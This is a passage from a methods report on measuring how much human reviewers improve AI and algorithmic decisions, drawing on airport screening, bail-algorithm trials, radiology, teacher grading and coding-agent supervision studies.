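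Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, checked whether officers' results on projected images reflect how well they find real prohibited items. They compared results from nearly 1.2 million projected images, shown to 728 officers at one European airport, with about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more of the projected items also found more of the real ones. An officer one standard deviation above average on projected items had nearly 1.5 times an average officer's odds of passing a covert test. But officers found 79% of the items in covert tests, a smaller share than they found of the projected items. Seeded errors can therefore show who is better at the job, or whether a team is improving, but they can overstate how many real threats people catch.

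Judging individual reviewers takes many seeded cases. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. About 100 images per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. For decisions that affect someone's job, they recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took an average of 481 images, but the average officer saw only 345 in six months. A hospital that plants ten errors per reviewer could estimate a large department's overall catch rate, but it couldn't fairly rank its reviewers.

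Seeded errors can also look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 51 officers rate 600 projected images. In 34% of them, the officers saw either a visual flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a later experiment, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers found that officers spotted threats more easily when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them. They estimate that removing this flaw would raise the share of missed images only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so it probably explains little of the gap between projected and real items. It seems more likely that the real items were harder to find for other reasons,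 such as deliberate concealment.

A second problem is that seeding may change the behaviour it measures. People are worse at finding things that rarely appear, and projected threats make threats appear more often. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes four experiments on whether such planted targets, with immediate feedback, make people better at finding rare ones. If they do, the measured catch rate would hold only while seeding continues. A one-off test would then be misleading, though the improvement would be a good reason to keep seeding.

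Seeded errors also don't measure harmful overrides, because a reviewer who rejected every output would catch every planted mistake. The airport data have the same gap. Officers stop many bags for ordinary reasons, such as large bottles of liquid, and the system's counts don't separate those stops from false alarms. An organization that rewards reviewers for catching seeded errors, without also checking whether they reject correct outputs, could easily make its decisions worse.

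### Which design for which question

| Question | Simplest design that answers it |
|---|---|
| Are the final decisions more accurate than the system's outputs? | Paired log, with reference answers for the overrides |
| What share of the system's errors do reviewers catch, and what share of its correct outputs do they spoil? | Paired log, with reference answers for all cases or a random sample of the rest |
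| Do people give up right answers after seeing a wrong output? | First judgement before the output appears |
| Does judging first improve the final decisions? | Random assignment of reviewers to judge first or see the output first |
| How much better are people with the system than without it? | Crossover with a washout period and a balanced order |
| How much of the agreement with the system would happen anyway? | Showing the output in a random half of cases |
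| Does a wrong output mislead people, or was the case just hard? | Showing the same case with right and wrong outputs at random |
| Does review change what happens to people afterwards? | Random assignment of live cases to review or no review |
| Do reviewers catch errors that are too rare to count? | Seeded errors, plus a check on harmful overrides |

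## Deciding what the right answer was

Calculations based on overrides are only valid if the reference answers are right. These answers often contain mistakes, and some ways of getting them favour the reviewer or the system. For some decisions, such as detaining a defendant, nobody can find out what the right answer was.

### Reference answers that favour one side

Suppose reviewers override 60 of a system's 1,000 yes-or-no outputs. They correct 40 errors and make 20 right answers wrong, so review raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. A study could report anything from a small loss to a large gain, depending on how the researchers get reference answers for the 60 cases.

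| Reference answers | Overrides counted as corrective | Overrides counted as harmful | Measured added value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 40 | 20 | +2.0 points |
| Wrong at random in 10% of cases | 38 | 22 | +1.6 points |
| Wrongly agree with the system on 30% of its 40 errors | 28 | 32 | −0.4 points |
| Wrongly agree with the reviewer on 30% of the 20 harmful overrides | 46 | 14 | +3.2 points |
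| Copied from the reviewer's final decisions | 60 | 0 | +6.0 points |

Researchers can easily score reviewers against their own decisions by accident. Hospital records usually contain the diagnosis that a doctor signed, so a researcher who takes reference answers from them may be comparing the doctor's decision with itself. Every override then counts as corrective, as in the last row. The same thing happens if a clinic treats the edited version of a drafted message as the correct one.

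Hiding the system's output from the experts who set the reference answers doesn't always stop them from favouring it. If the system learned from the same experts' earlier answers, it may have learned their mistakes too. When a reviewer corrects one of those mistakes, the experts will count the correction as an error.

Random mistakes do less damage. On a yes-or-no question, a wrong reference answer makes a corrective override look harmful, or the reverse. If a share q of the reference answers is wrong at random, then on average

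measured added value = (1 − 2q) × true added value

If a random 10% of the reference answers are wrong, measured gains and losses both shrink by a fifth. Random mistakes make small differences harder to detect, but they can't make a true gain look like a loss on average unless more than half of the reference answers are wrong.

Wrong reference answers distort the catch rate more, especially when the system is very accurate. Suppose a system is wrong on 10 of 1,000 cases and the reference answers are wrong, at random, on 30. The system will appear to make about 39 errors, but in about 30 of those cases the system will be right and the reference answer wrong. A reviewer who corrects half of the real errors and changes nothing else will seem to catch only about 12% of the errors. Researchers can ask other experts to recheck the apparent errors. They should also have a sample of the apparent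 successes rechecked, because rechecking only the apparent errors can raise the system's score but never lower it.

As with the paired log, an expert panel needs to judge only the disagreements to measure the added value of review. But it is a mistake to count every agreement as correct. Suppose the system in the example made 100 errors, and reviewers corrected 40, missed 60 and introduced 20 new ones. The panel never sees the 60 missed errors, so the catch rate appears to be 100% instead of 40%. Review also seems to halve the number of errors, from 40 to 20, when it really cut them by a fifth, from 100 to 80. Such shared errors can be common. In Shi and colleagues' safety questions, the humans and the AI were both wrong on 22% of items.

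Follow-up tests leave some right answers unknown when doctors order them only after a positive decision. Suppose a hospital takes a biopsy only if the final decision is "disease". A reviewer changes 50 outputs from "disease" to "no disease", and 10 of those patients are ill. The reviewer also changes 20 outputs in the other direction, and 5 of those patients are ill. That makes 45 corrective overrides and 25 harmful ones, a net gain of 20 correct decisions.

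But only the 20 patients with a final decision of "disease" get a biopsy. If researchers leave out everyone else, they count 5 corrective overrides and 15 harmful ones, a net loss of 10. If they assume that everyone without a biopsy is healthy, they count 55 corrective overrides and 15 harmful ones, a net gain of 40. Medical researchers call this verification bias. A hospital can reduce it by testing a random sample of the patients whom reviewers cleared, or by following all patients long enough for missed disease to become apparent.

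### Conduct that nobody can observe

A court can see whether a defendant returns for trial and whether the police arrest them again only if the judge releases them. Nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done, and no follow-up test can reveal it. Statisticians call such data selective labels, because the outcome is known only for cases decided one way.

The missing outcomes are often the ones that matter most for measuring review. Suppose an algorithm recommends release and the judge detains the defendant instead. The override corrected an error if the defendant would have missed a court date and was harmful if the defendant would have behaved well, but the court's records are the same in both cases.

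Scoring the algorithm only on people whom judges released can mislead researchers, because judges chose those people partly using information that isn't in the data. If judges detain the most dangerous of the defendants with low risk scores, the ones they release will make the algorithm look safer than it is.

Another option is to assume first that none of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and then that all of them would have. When Angelova and colleagues tried this with their bail data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98% depending on the assumption, which is too wide a range to be useful. Researchers need some source of random variation to narrow it.

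### The Dane County trial

In the Dane County trial, a judge saw the risk tool's recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random. The tool, called the Public Safety Assessment, uses a defendant's age and nine factors about their criminal history, but not race or gender. It scores the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a risk of violent crime. A fixed formula then recommends either cash bail or a signature bond, which requires no deposit.

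Ben-Michael and colleagues report how often the judge and the tool agreed.

| Tool's recommendation | Judge's decision | Recommendation hidden (943 cases) | Recommendation shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |

In both groups, about 70% of the disagreements were cases where the judge was more lenient.

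Ben-Michael and colleagues define a right decision by how the person would behave on a signature bond. Giving a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves is an error, and so is demanding cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. They separately analyzed missed court dates (18% of cases), new crimes of any kind (25%) and new violent crimes (5%).

Showing the judge the recommendation had no significant effect on either kind of error for any of the three outcomes. The researchers also looked separately at cases where the tool recommended cash bail and cases where it recommended a signature bond. They found no clear sign that seeing the recommendation helped the judge override it correctly.

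They could estimate this effect without learning how many people got cash bail needlessly. Here are invented results for 1,000 cases in each group.

| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, behaved well | 560 | 558 |
| Signature bond, misbehaved | 190 | 182 |
| Cash bail, conduct on a signature bond unknown | 250 | 260 |

Because chance decided which cases went into which group, the share of people who would behave well on a signature bond should be the same in both. Suppose it is 700 out of 1,000. In the hidden group, 560 of those 700 got a signature bond, so the other 140 must have got cash bail needlessly. In the shown group, the number is 700 − 558, or 142. If 800 people would behave well instead, the numbers are 240 and 242. The difference is two either way, because the unknown total cancels:

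needless bail when shown − needless bail when hidden = (total − 558) − (total − 560) = 2

In this example, showing the recommendation adds two needless demands for bail per 1,000 cases and prevents eight releases that end badly, for a net reduction of six errors. The judge's overall error rate remains unknown because it depends on how many of the 1,000 people would behave well if released. With the recommendation hidden, the rate is 33% if 700 would and 43% if 800 would.

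In a real trial, random assignment makes the two totals equal only on average, so the result has a margin of error. The method also assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. If a judge told defendants that the tool had rated them as dangerous, they might behave differently, and the totals would no longer cancel.

### Why the tool alone gets only a range

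This cancelling applies to the benefit of assistance but not to the added value of review, because the tool never decided any cases by itself.

The judge saw the tool's recommendation in 948 cases. In 716 of them, the judge and the tool agreed, so review made no difference. In 162, the judge gave a signature bond against the tool's advice, and the researchers could see what happened next. In the remaining 70, the judge demanded cash bail against the tool's advice, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond.

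Suppose 50 of the 162 people committed a new crime. The judge was then right about 112 of them and wrong about 50, a net gain of 62. If all 70 people whose conduct is unknown would have behaved well, the judge was wrong about every one, and review made eight more errors than the tool alone. If all 70 would have committed a crime, review made 132 fewer. The added value of review is therefore between −0.8 and +13.9 percentage points, and a larger trial wouldn't show where in that range it falls. Random assignment can narrow the range a little, because the cases with the recommendation hidden provide more evidence about how people with lenient recommendations behave.

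A range of the same width can be decisive when the outcome is rarer. If only 10 of the 162 people committed a violent crime, the added value of review would be between +7.6 and +22.4 points. This probably explains much of the actual pattern. With both kinds of error weighted equally, the judge clearly made fewer errors than the tool on violent crime. For new crimes of any kind, the comparison was inconclusive overall, but for non-white defendants the tool clearly made more errors than the judge working without it.

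Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested what happens if one kind of error is worse than the other. On violent crime, the judge without the tool was clearly better than the tool alone if needlessly requiring cash bail was at least 0.35 times as bad as releasing someone who then committed a violent crime. For new crimes of any kind, needless bail had to be at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. An early version of the paper describes the tool as significantly less accurate on missed court dates when the two errors count equally, but its test of unequal weights supports this overall only if needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. The tool was never clearly better, even if needless bail was only a hundredth as bad as the other error.

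The violent-crime result is less impressive than it looks because only about one case in 20 leads to a violent crime. Nearly all cash bail is therefore needless by this measure, so requiring it less often will usually produce fewer errors. Giving everyone a signature bond would very probably have produced fewer errors than either the judge or the tool did.

The same method can test rules that nobody used in the trial, if researchers can work out what each rule would have recommended in every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a large language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and a signature bond. Llama 3 would also have required needless cash bail more often than the judge did.

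All these results are provisional. In the published version, Ben-Michael and colleagues say they used about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial and describe the findings as an illustration of the method. They also looked for the kinds of case in which the judge should see the tool's recommendation. The best simple rule showed the recommendation only for defendants with fairly high scores and a flag for violence. Following that rule would have lowered the judge's error rate by about one percentage point.

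### Sixty-two judges who all saw the score

All the judges in Angelova and colleagues' data saw the algorithm's report, so the researchers used the court's rota as their source of random variation instead. The court ran day and night with 62 judges on rotating shifts, so chance largely determined which judge handled a given defendant. The data covered 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020.

The algorithm would release every defendant with a risk score below some cut-off. No judge releases all of them, but some release nearly all and others release fewer. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for this group against the share of released defendants who missed court or got arrested. They drew a straight line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The value at that end of the line estimates the share of the whole group, including those whom judges detained, who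 would miss court or get arrested if everyone were released.

By repeating this for different cut-offs, the researchers estimated what share of released defendants would misbehave if the algorithm matched each judge's release rate. If a court released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, it would release just over 80% of defendants, and an estimated 13.8% of those would misbehave. If it released everybody, the figure would be 14.7%. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved.

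So the misconduct rate among the people the judges released was higher than it would have been if they had released everyone. The people they detained must, on average, have been safer than the people they released. The figures imply that only about 9% of those detained would have misbehaved, although this estimate is very imprecise.

The extended line is the weak point, because nobody observed the outcomes at its end. The researchers therefore tried a more cautious version, extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and then assuming the best and the worst about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis. This result is far more informative than the range of 0% to 98%, because at the lower scores at least one judge had usually released everybody.

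The estimate that nearly 70% of judges did no better than random release is less secure. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all judges. The differences between judges do seem to reflect more than luck. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. If the misconduct rate predicted from a judge's earlier cases was one point higher relative to the algorithm, the judge's rate in the later cases was, on average, 0.69 points higher.

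### How both bail studies can be right

| | Ben-Michael and colleagues | Angelova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What chance decided | Whether the judge saw the recommendation | Which judge handled the case |
| How they dealt with unknown conduct | Calculated a range | Extended a line to a 100% release rate |
| What they compared | Total errors, including needless cash bail | Misconduct among released defendants |
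| How strict the algorithm was | As strict as its own recommendations | As strict as each judge |
| Human decisions compared with the algorithm | Fewer errors on violent crime, less needless bail | More misconduct for 90% of judges |

The studies took place in different courts with different tools, and the Dane County judge may have been good at the job. But comparing a judge with a stricter tool could produce the same contrast even if the judges and tools were identical. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 defendants, 50 would commit a violent crime if released on a signature bond.

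| | Demands for cash bail | Needless demands | Violent crimes after a signature bond | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who chooses at random | 240 | 228 | 38 | 266 |
| Tool with its own cut-off | 360 | 330 | 20 | 350 |
| Tool with a cut-off matched to the judge | 240 | 218 | 28 | 246 |

This judge has no skill, yet makes 84 fewer errors than the tool does with its own cut-off. At the same release rate, the tool makes 20 fewer errors than the judge. The example shows that when the outcome is rare, making fewer total errors than a stricter tool is weak evidence of skill. It doesn't show that the Dane County judge lacked skill.

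The unmatched comparison is still useful to a county that must use the tool's recommendations unchanged, because it shows how many errors they would produce.

### Portfolios that investors bought or passed over

If a customer turns down an investment portfolio, anyone can still use market prices to calculate how it would have performed. This works because a small investor's decision to buy doesn't noticeably affect those prices.

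In the newsletter article *AI Meets DIY*, Swedroe summarizes a May 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman that took advantage of this. They obtained data from an American investment adviser whose customers built portfolios by talking to an AI based on ChatGPT models. Between February and June 2024, the AI recommended 4,535 portfolios in 3,141 conversations, and customers bought about 10% of the portfolios.

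The researchers compared the portfolios customers bought with those they passed over, using the Sharpe ratio, which is a portfolio's return, minus what a safe investment would have earned, divided by how much the return fluctuates. The portfolios they bought had lower Sharpe ratios because they were riskier but didn't earn better returns. More financially sophisticated customers were no better at choosing.

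Customers also seemed to make the recommendations worse as conversations went on. In conversations that produced several portfolios, the last consistently did worse than the first. Over two quarters, each additional customer message was associated with a 2.1% lower Sharpe ratio, and naming a particular stock or fund with a 9.5% lower one. Customers tended to push the AI towards fewer investments and stocks that had recently risen.

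These results, unlike those of the bail studies, don't depend on assumptions about unseen outcomes, but they have other limits. The researchers observed what customers did instead of assigning it at random, so customers who sent more messages may have differed in other ways. Comparing portfolios within one conversation removes some of that worry. The data also cover only a few months of recommendations, and two quarters is a short time to judge an investment. The customers' choices might look better in a different market.

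A lower Sharpe ratio also may not mean that a customer chose wrongly. Someone with plenty of savings elsewhere may knowingly want a risky portfolio. Some of the evidence suggests that customers were not choosing so deliberately. The odds of buying were 43.2% higher when the AI's tone was positive instead of neutral, and tone has nothing to do with how much risk a person can afford. But researchers can't tell whether a choice was a mistake unless they ask customers what they wanted.

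### When the reviewer has a broader aim

The same difficulty arises whenever researchers score people on something narrower than what those people are trying to achieve. Suppose a judge and an algorithm each choose 20 defendants to release from the same group. The algorithm chooses the 20 with the lowest risk of missing a court date, and five of them miss one. The judge includes several parents of young children, knowing they are riskier, and eight of the judge's 20 miss one. The judge looks less accurate than the algorithm but may have predicted every defendant's risk perfectly and thought the extra risk worth taking.

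This objection is weaker for the bail study than for most studies. By law, judges in that city may consider only whether a defendant will miss court or get arrested. Angelova and colleagues contrast this with sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims and an algorithm often predicts outcomes relevant to only some of them. A sentencing judge who departs from a prediction of reoffending may be doing what the law requires.

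Judges could still have had other aims, so the researchers checked several. To account for judges who cared mostly about serious crime, they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. On that measure, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm, almost the same share as before. The researchers also checked whether the less accurate judges were fairer, as they should have been if they were giving up accuracy for racial fairness. Instead, the judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to beat it on fairness, measured by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk.

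These checks make it unlikely that the judges' aims explain the main result, but they can't cover every possible aim. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that a judge who pursues an aim the law forbids still does worse than the algorithm at the legal task, though not necessarily because the judge predicts poorly.

Other studies suggest that judges do respond to more than a defendant's risk. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote on their re-election, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Defendants were presumably no more dangerous in those few weeks, so the judges were probably thinking about how voters would react.

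Recommendations can also change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail decisions, some made with an algorithm's recommendation and some without. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40%, possibly because judges expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. If so, a judge's choice to follow or override an algorithm may partly reflect a wish to avoid blame.

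The target can also be a poor measure for a judge who cares only about crime. Courts record arrests, not crimes, so a person who commits a crime without getting caught counts as safe. If police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, these mistakes won't be random. An algorithm built to predict arrests will tend to repeat them, and researchers who score it on arrests will count the repeated mistakes as correct predictions. A judge who allows for uneven policing could therefore predict crime better than the algorithm and still score worse.

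Another problem, which Ben-Michael and colleagues point out, is that their method considers only what people would do on a signature bond, though the best decision may also depend on what they would do if the judge demanded cash bail. Many people pay the bail and go free, and some of them will commit a crime either way. The method counts cash bail as the right decision for them even though it doesn't prevent the crime. A judge who reserves cash bail for people it would deter could therefore seem to make more errors. Counting only preventable crimes would require knowing how each person would behave after both decisions, but only one can be observed.

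An organization can partly address this by asking reviewers to record the reason for each override when they make it. If a judge writes "will come to court", researchers can check that prediction against what happened. If the judge writes "has children at home", researchers can learn little from the override about the judge's skill at predicting misconduct. A court that values such overrides needs to measure their effect on families instead of claiming that they make its predictions more accurate.

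## Whether reviewers in a study behave like reviewers at work

Even with perfect reference answers, a study measures only how reviewers behave in that study. Reviewers who see many errors, have plenty of time and know they are being watched may have a different catch rate and false-override rate than they would on an ordinary working day.

| Condition in the study | Measured catch rate, compared with work | Measured false-override rate, compared with work |
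|---|---|---|
| Errors are more common | Too high | Too high |
| Sessions are short | About right or slightly too high | Probably too high |
| Reviewers know it is a test | Unclear | Unclear |
| No time pressure | Probably too high | Unclear |
| No feedback, although work provides it | Unclear | Probably too high |
| No facts from outside the file | Probably too low | Unclear |
| Hand-picked cases | Depends on which errors | Depends on which correct outputs |

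Much of the evidence for these directions comes from people who searched images without seeing an AI's answer, so it is only a rough guide to how people review AI answers.

### When errors are rare

People often miss things that seldom appear. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that started this line of research, in which Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1% and the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%.

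Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists at work miss more cancers because cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six of them later read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, they missed 12%. They raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, though that difference could be due to chance. The laboratory session changed both the setting and the frequency of cancer, so the study can't completely separate their effects.

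*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one (g = 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other things did not clearly change (g = 0.13). Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

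For a reviewer, the target is a wrong output, and reporting it means overriding the system. If reviewers respond in the same way, rare errors will lower both the catch rate and the false-override rate. Rates from a study with frequent errors can then underestimate how much reviewers help at work. Suppose half of the outputs in a study are wrong, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors and spoil 5% of the correct outputs, which raises accuracy by 37.5 percentage points. Suppose also that the system is wrong only 5% of the time at work. With the study's rates, the equation for added value predicts a loss of about 0.8 points. But equally skilled reviewers who have become more reluctant to override might correct 60% of the errors and spoil only 1.3% of the correct outputs (on the bell-curve assumption used earlier for X-rays). They would raise accuracy by about 1.8 points.

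So the study overstates the catch rate, yet anyone who adjusts only for the system's error rate would wrongly conclude that review does harm.

Reluctance may not be the only cause of misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses to drifting attention, based on an experiment with 60 people. A reviewer who stops paying attention on half of the cases, and accepts those outputs, halves both the rate at which they reject wrong outputs and the rate at which they reject correct ones. That halves any gain or loss from review but can't turn one into the other. Planting errors might help with either problem.

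Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because the feedback kept reminding them how rare targets were. Most reviewers at work get no such reminders, so laboratory studies that give constant feedback may exaggerate the effect. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and stretched a rare category to include more borderline cases. A reviewer who seldom sees a serious error might similarly start correcting matters of taste as if they were errors.

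### Long shifts

During and after the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. This decline became known as the vigilance decrement, and it would cause short experiments to overestimate the performance of reviewers who work long shifts. Experimental sessions tend to be short. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed six radiology studies in which readers assessed between 27 and 100 cases in a session.

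Records from real work are more reassuring. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed how 360 experts in England read the mammograms of about 1.07 million women. The share of cancers the experts found didn't measurably change as they read up to 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same session, the share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, and the time they took per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55. Easier cases at the end of a session don't seem to explain the drop in callbacks, because in part of the data two experts read each batch in opposite orders, and both called back fewer women as they went on.

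A study that stops after 30 cases may therefore overstate how many false alarms experts raise over a working day. It may also slightly overstate the share of cancers they catch, because an earlier Norwegian study found a small drop in cancers detected alongside a larger drop in false alarms.

People who review AI might not hold up equally well, for two reasons. Unlike Mackworth's observers, the English experts could work at their own pace and choose their breaks. They also had to search every image themselves, whereas a tired reviewer of AI can accept the answer on the screen without checking it.

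### Tests, time and missing facts

Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, found that radiologists performed better and differed less from one another in the clinic than when they read the same mammograms in a laboratory. This may be consistent with the result from Evans and colleagues, since radiologists could miss more cancers in the clinic and still do better overall by raising fewer false alarms. The room itself may matter little, as *Radiologist Self-training* reports no significant overall difference between Australian radiologists who read test mammograms at a workshop and those who read them at their workplace. However, both groups were reading test sets rather than screening patients.

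Time pressure probably lowers the catch rate. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that scarce time and productivity targets push officials to accept outputs routinely. This is an opinion piece, but the mechanism is plausible. The law students who reviewed default judgments had far more time per case than the court's own attorneys do. Hurried reviewers who accept more outputs unread would also spoil fewer correct ones, unless haste makes them change outputs carelessly.

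Withholding facts from reviewers has the opposite effect. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which professional radiologists performed better when given information the AI lacked but not, on average, when given the AI's predictions. A study that limits reviewers to the file the AI saw leaves out any broken-leg facts, so it probably understates the catch rate. The effect on the false-override rate is harder to predict, because the weaker bail judges made worse decisions when they used extra information.

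### A wrong grade from a colleague or an AI

Reviewers may also respond to where they think an output came from. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to each review one piece of student work that had been wrongly graded 5 out of 10. They randomly varied whether the work deserved an 8, making the grade too harsh, or a 2, making it too lenient. They also randomly varied whether the teacher was told that a colleague or an AI had given the grade. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out.

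The researchers measured the gap between each teacher's grade and the fair grade. The gap was 3 for a teacher who left the 5 unchanged and 0 for one who fully corrected it.

| | Average gap, grade labelled as a colleague's | Average gap, grade labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Grade too harsh | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Grade too lenient | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Teachers corrected less of a harsh error when they thought an AI had made it. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the AI label increased the uncorrected error by 0.3 points, or 22%. With lenient errors, the label made no significant difference. So the experiment shows that teachers deferred to AI when it was too strict, but not that they defer to it in general.

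Teachers corrected little of the error under either label, and this mattered more than which label they saw. On average, about half or more of the three-point error remained, even though the checklist practically gave them the fair grade. Some may have believed that a fair grade depends on more than the number of correct answers. In their comments, several mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances.

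Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers accepted the harsh AI grade because harshness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this is weak, because teachers rated the grader only after choosing their own grade, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether the error was harsh or lenient.

Because every grade was wrong, the experiment can't measure a false-override rate. It also removed the ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue of ordinary grading, and the researchers acknowledge that these could make teachers either more or less willing to accept an AI's grade. The experiment suggests that the catch rate may depend on the direction of the error, so a study that plants only lenient errors could miss a problem with harsh ones.

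### Code that passed its checks

AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves, hand people a whole program or report rather than a single answer such as a grade. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks didn't reveal. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

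Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect remained (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An organization that asks reviewers to escalate only the work they feel unsure about would therefore miss most failures like these.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but often did nothing that could have exposed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect through relevant tests or questions in 35 cases, recognized what it meant in 30 and fixed the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects without such checks.

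Reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This suggests that time matters, but they presumably spent some of the extra minutes repairing the code after finding the defect.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second half, but their checks more often led them to recognize the defect. Feedback may have taught them what to look for, though practice could also explain the change. Being in a study can also make some people unusually suspicious and others unusually careless. One participant began to suspect "a trap in the questions", while another said the tasks "felt low stakes" and put in less effort.

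Seeing the agent fail visibly may have made participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this evidence is only suggestive. If the pattern holds up, reviewers of reliable systems may miss more silent defects, because correct outputs nearly always come between a visible failure and the next silent defect.

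The catch rate at work is hard to predict. Two-thirds of the agent's initial programs were defective, which probably made participants more watchful than they would be with a good agent. On the other hand, most rated themselves as intermediate programmers, and the seven advanced ones fixed 57% of their silent defects. The choice of defects mattered even more. Catch rates ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so researchers could have produced a much higher or lower overall rate by planting different defects.

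### Scoring a long piece of work

In a long piece of work, noticing an error and fixing it become separate steps, and one output can contain several errors. If a report has three errors and the reviewer fixes two, scoring the whole report as right or wrong gives the reviewer no credit, because the report is wrong both before and after review. Researchers should count individual errors, and weight them if some are much more serious than others.

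Even a small false-override rate can also outweigh a reviewer's corrections. Suppose a report contains 20 statements and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Without review, about 67% of reports will be entirely correct. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the wrong statements and spoils 1% of the right ones lowers that share to about 64%, because right statements are much more common.

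For code, researchers can run the same full set of tests on the agent's first complete version and on the final one. Tests that go from failing to passing count as corrections, and those that go from passing to failing count as damage. Researchers need to save the first version before the reviewer asks for any changes, because each request alters what the agent produces next.

### Which cases reach the reviewer

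Under referral, the most that review can add to accuracy is

largest possible added value = share of cases sent for review × error rate among those cases

*Beyond accuracy* didn't test any reviewers, but it provides the numbers to calculate this. GPT-4o sorted 1,200 questions put to the British prime minister into 21 topics, under eight different set-ups. Under a hypothetical rule, a person would review every answer that the model scored below 0.99. That would be between 0.9% and 41.0% of the answers, depending on the set-up. The last two rows below follow from the other figures if reviewers never make a mistake.

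| | Default set-up | Model reasons before answering |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of all answers | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Answers sent for review | 36.0% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy of answers not sent | 83.6% | 68.7% |
| Highest possible accuracy after review | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| Largest possible added value | 19.9 points | 0.5 points |

With the default set-up, perfect reviewers could correct about two-thirds of the model's errors. When the model reasoned first, they could correct almost none, and better training or more time per case wouldn't help. The procedure sometimes took the confidence score from a point in the text before the final answer, so it may not have measured confidence in that answer, and the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an organization could make the same mistake and still truthfully say that a person reviews every uncertain case.

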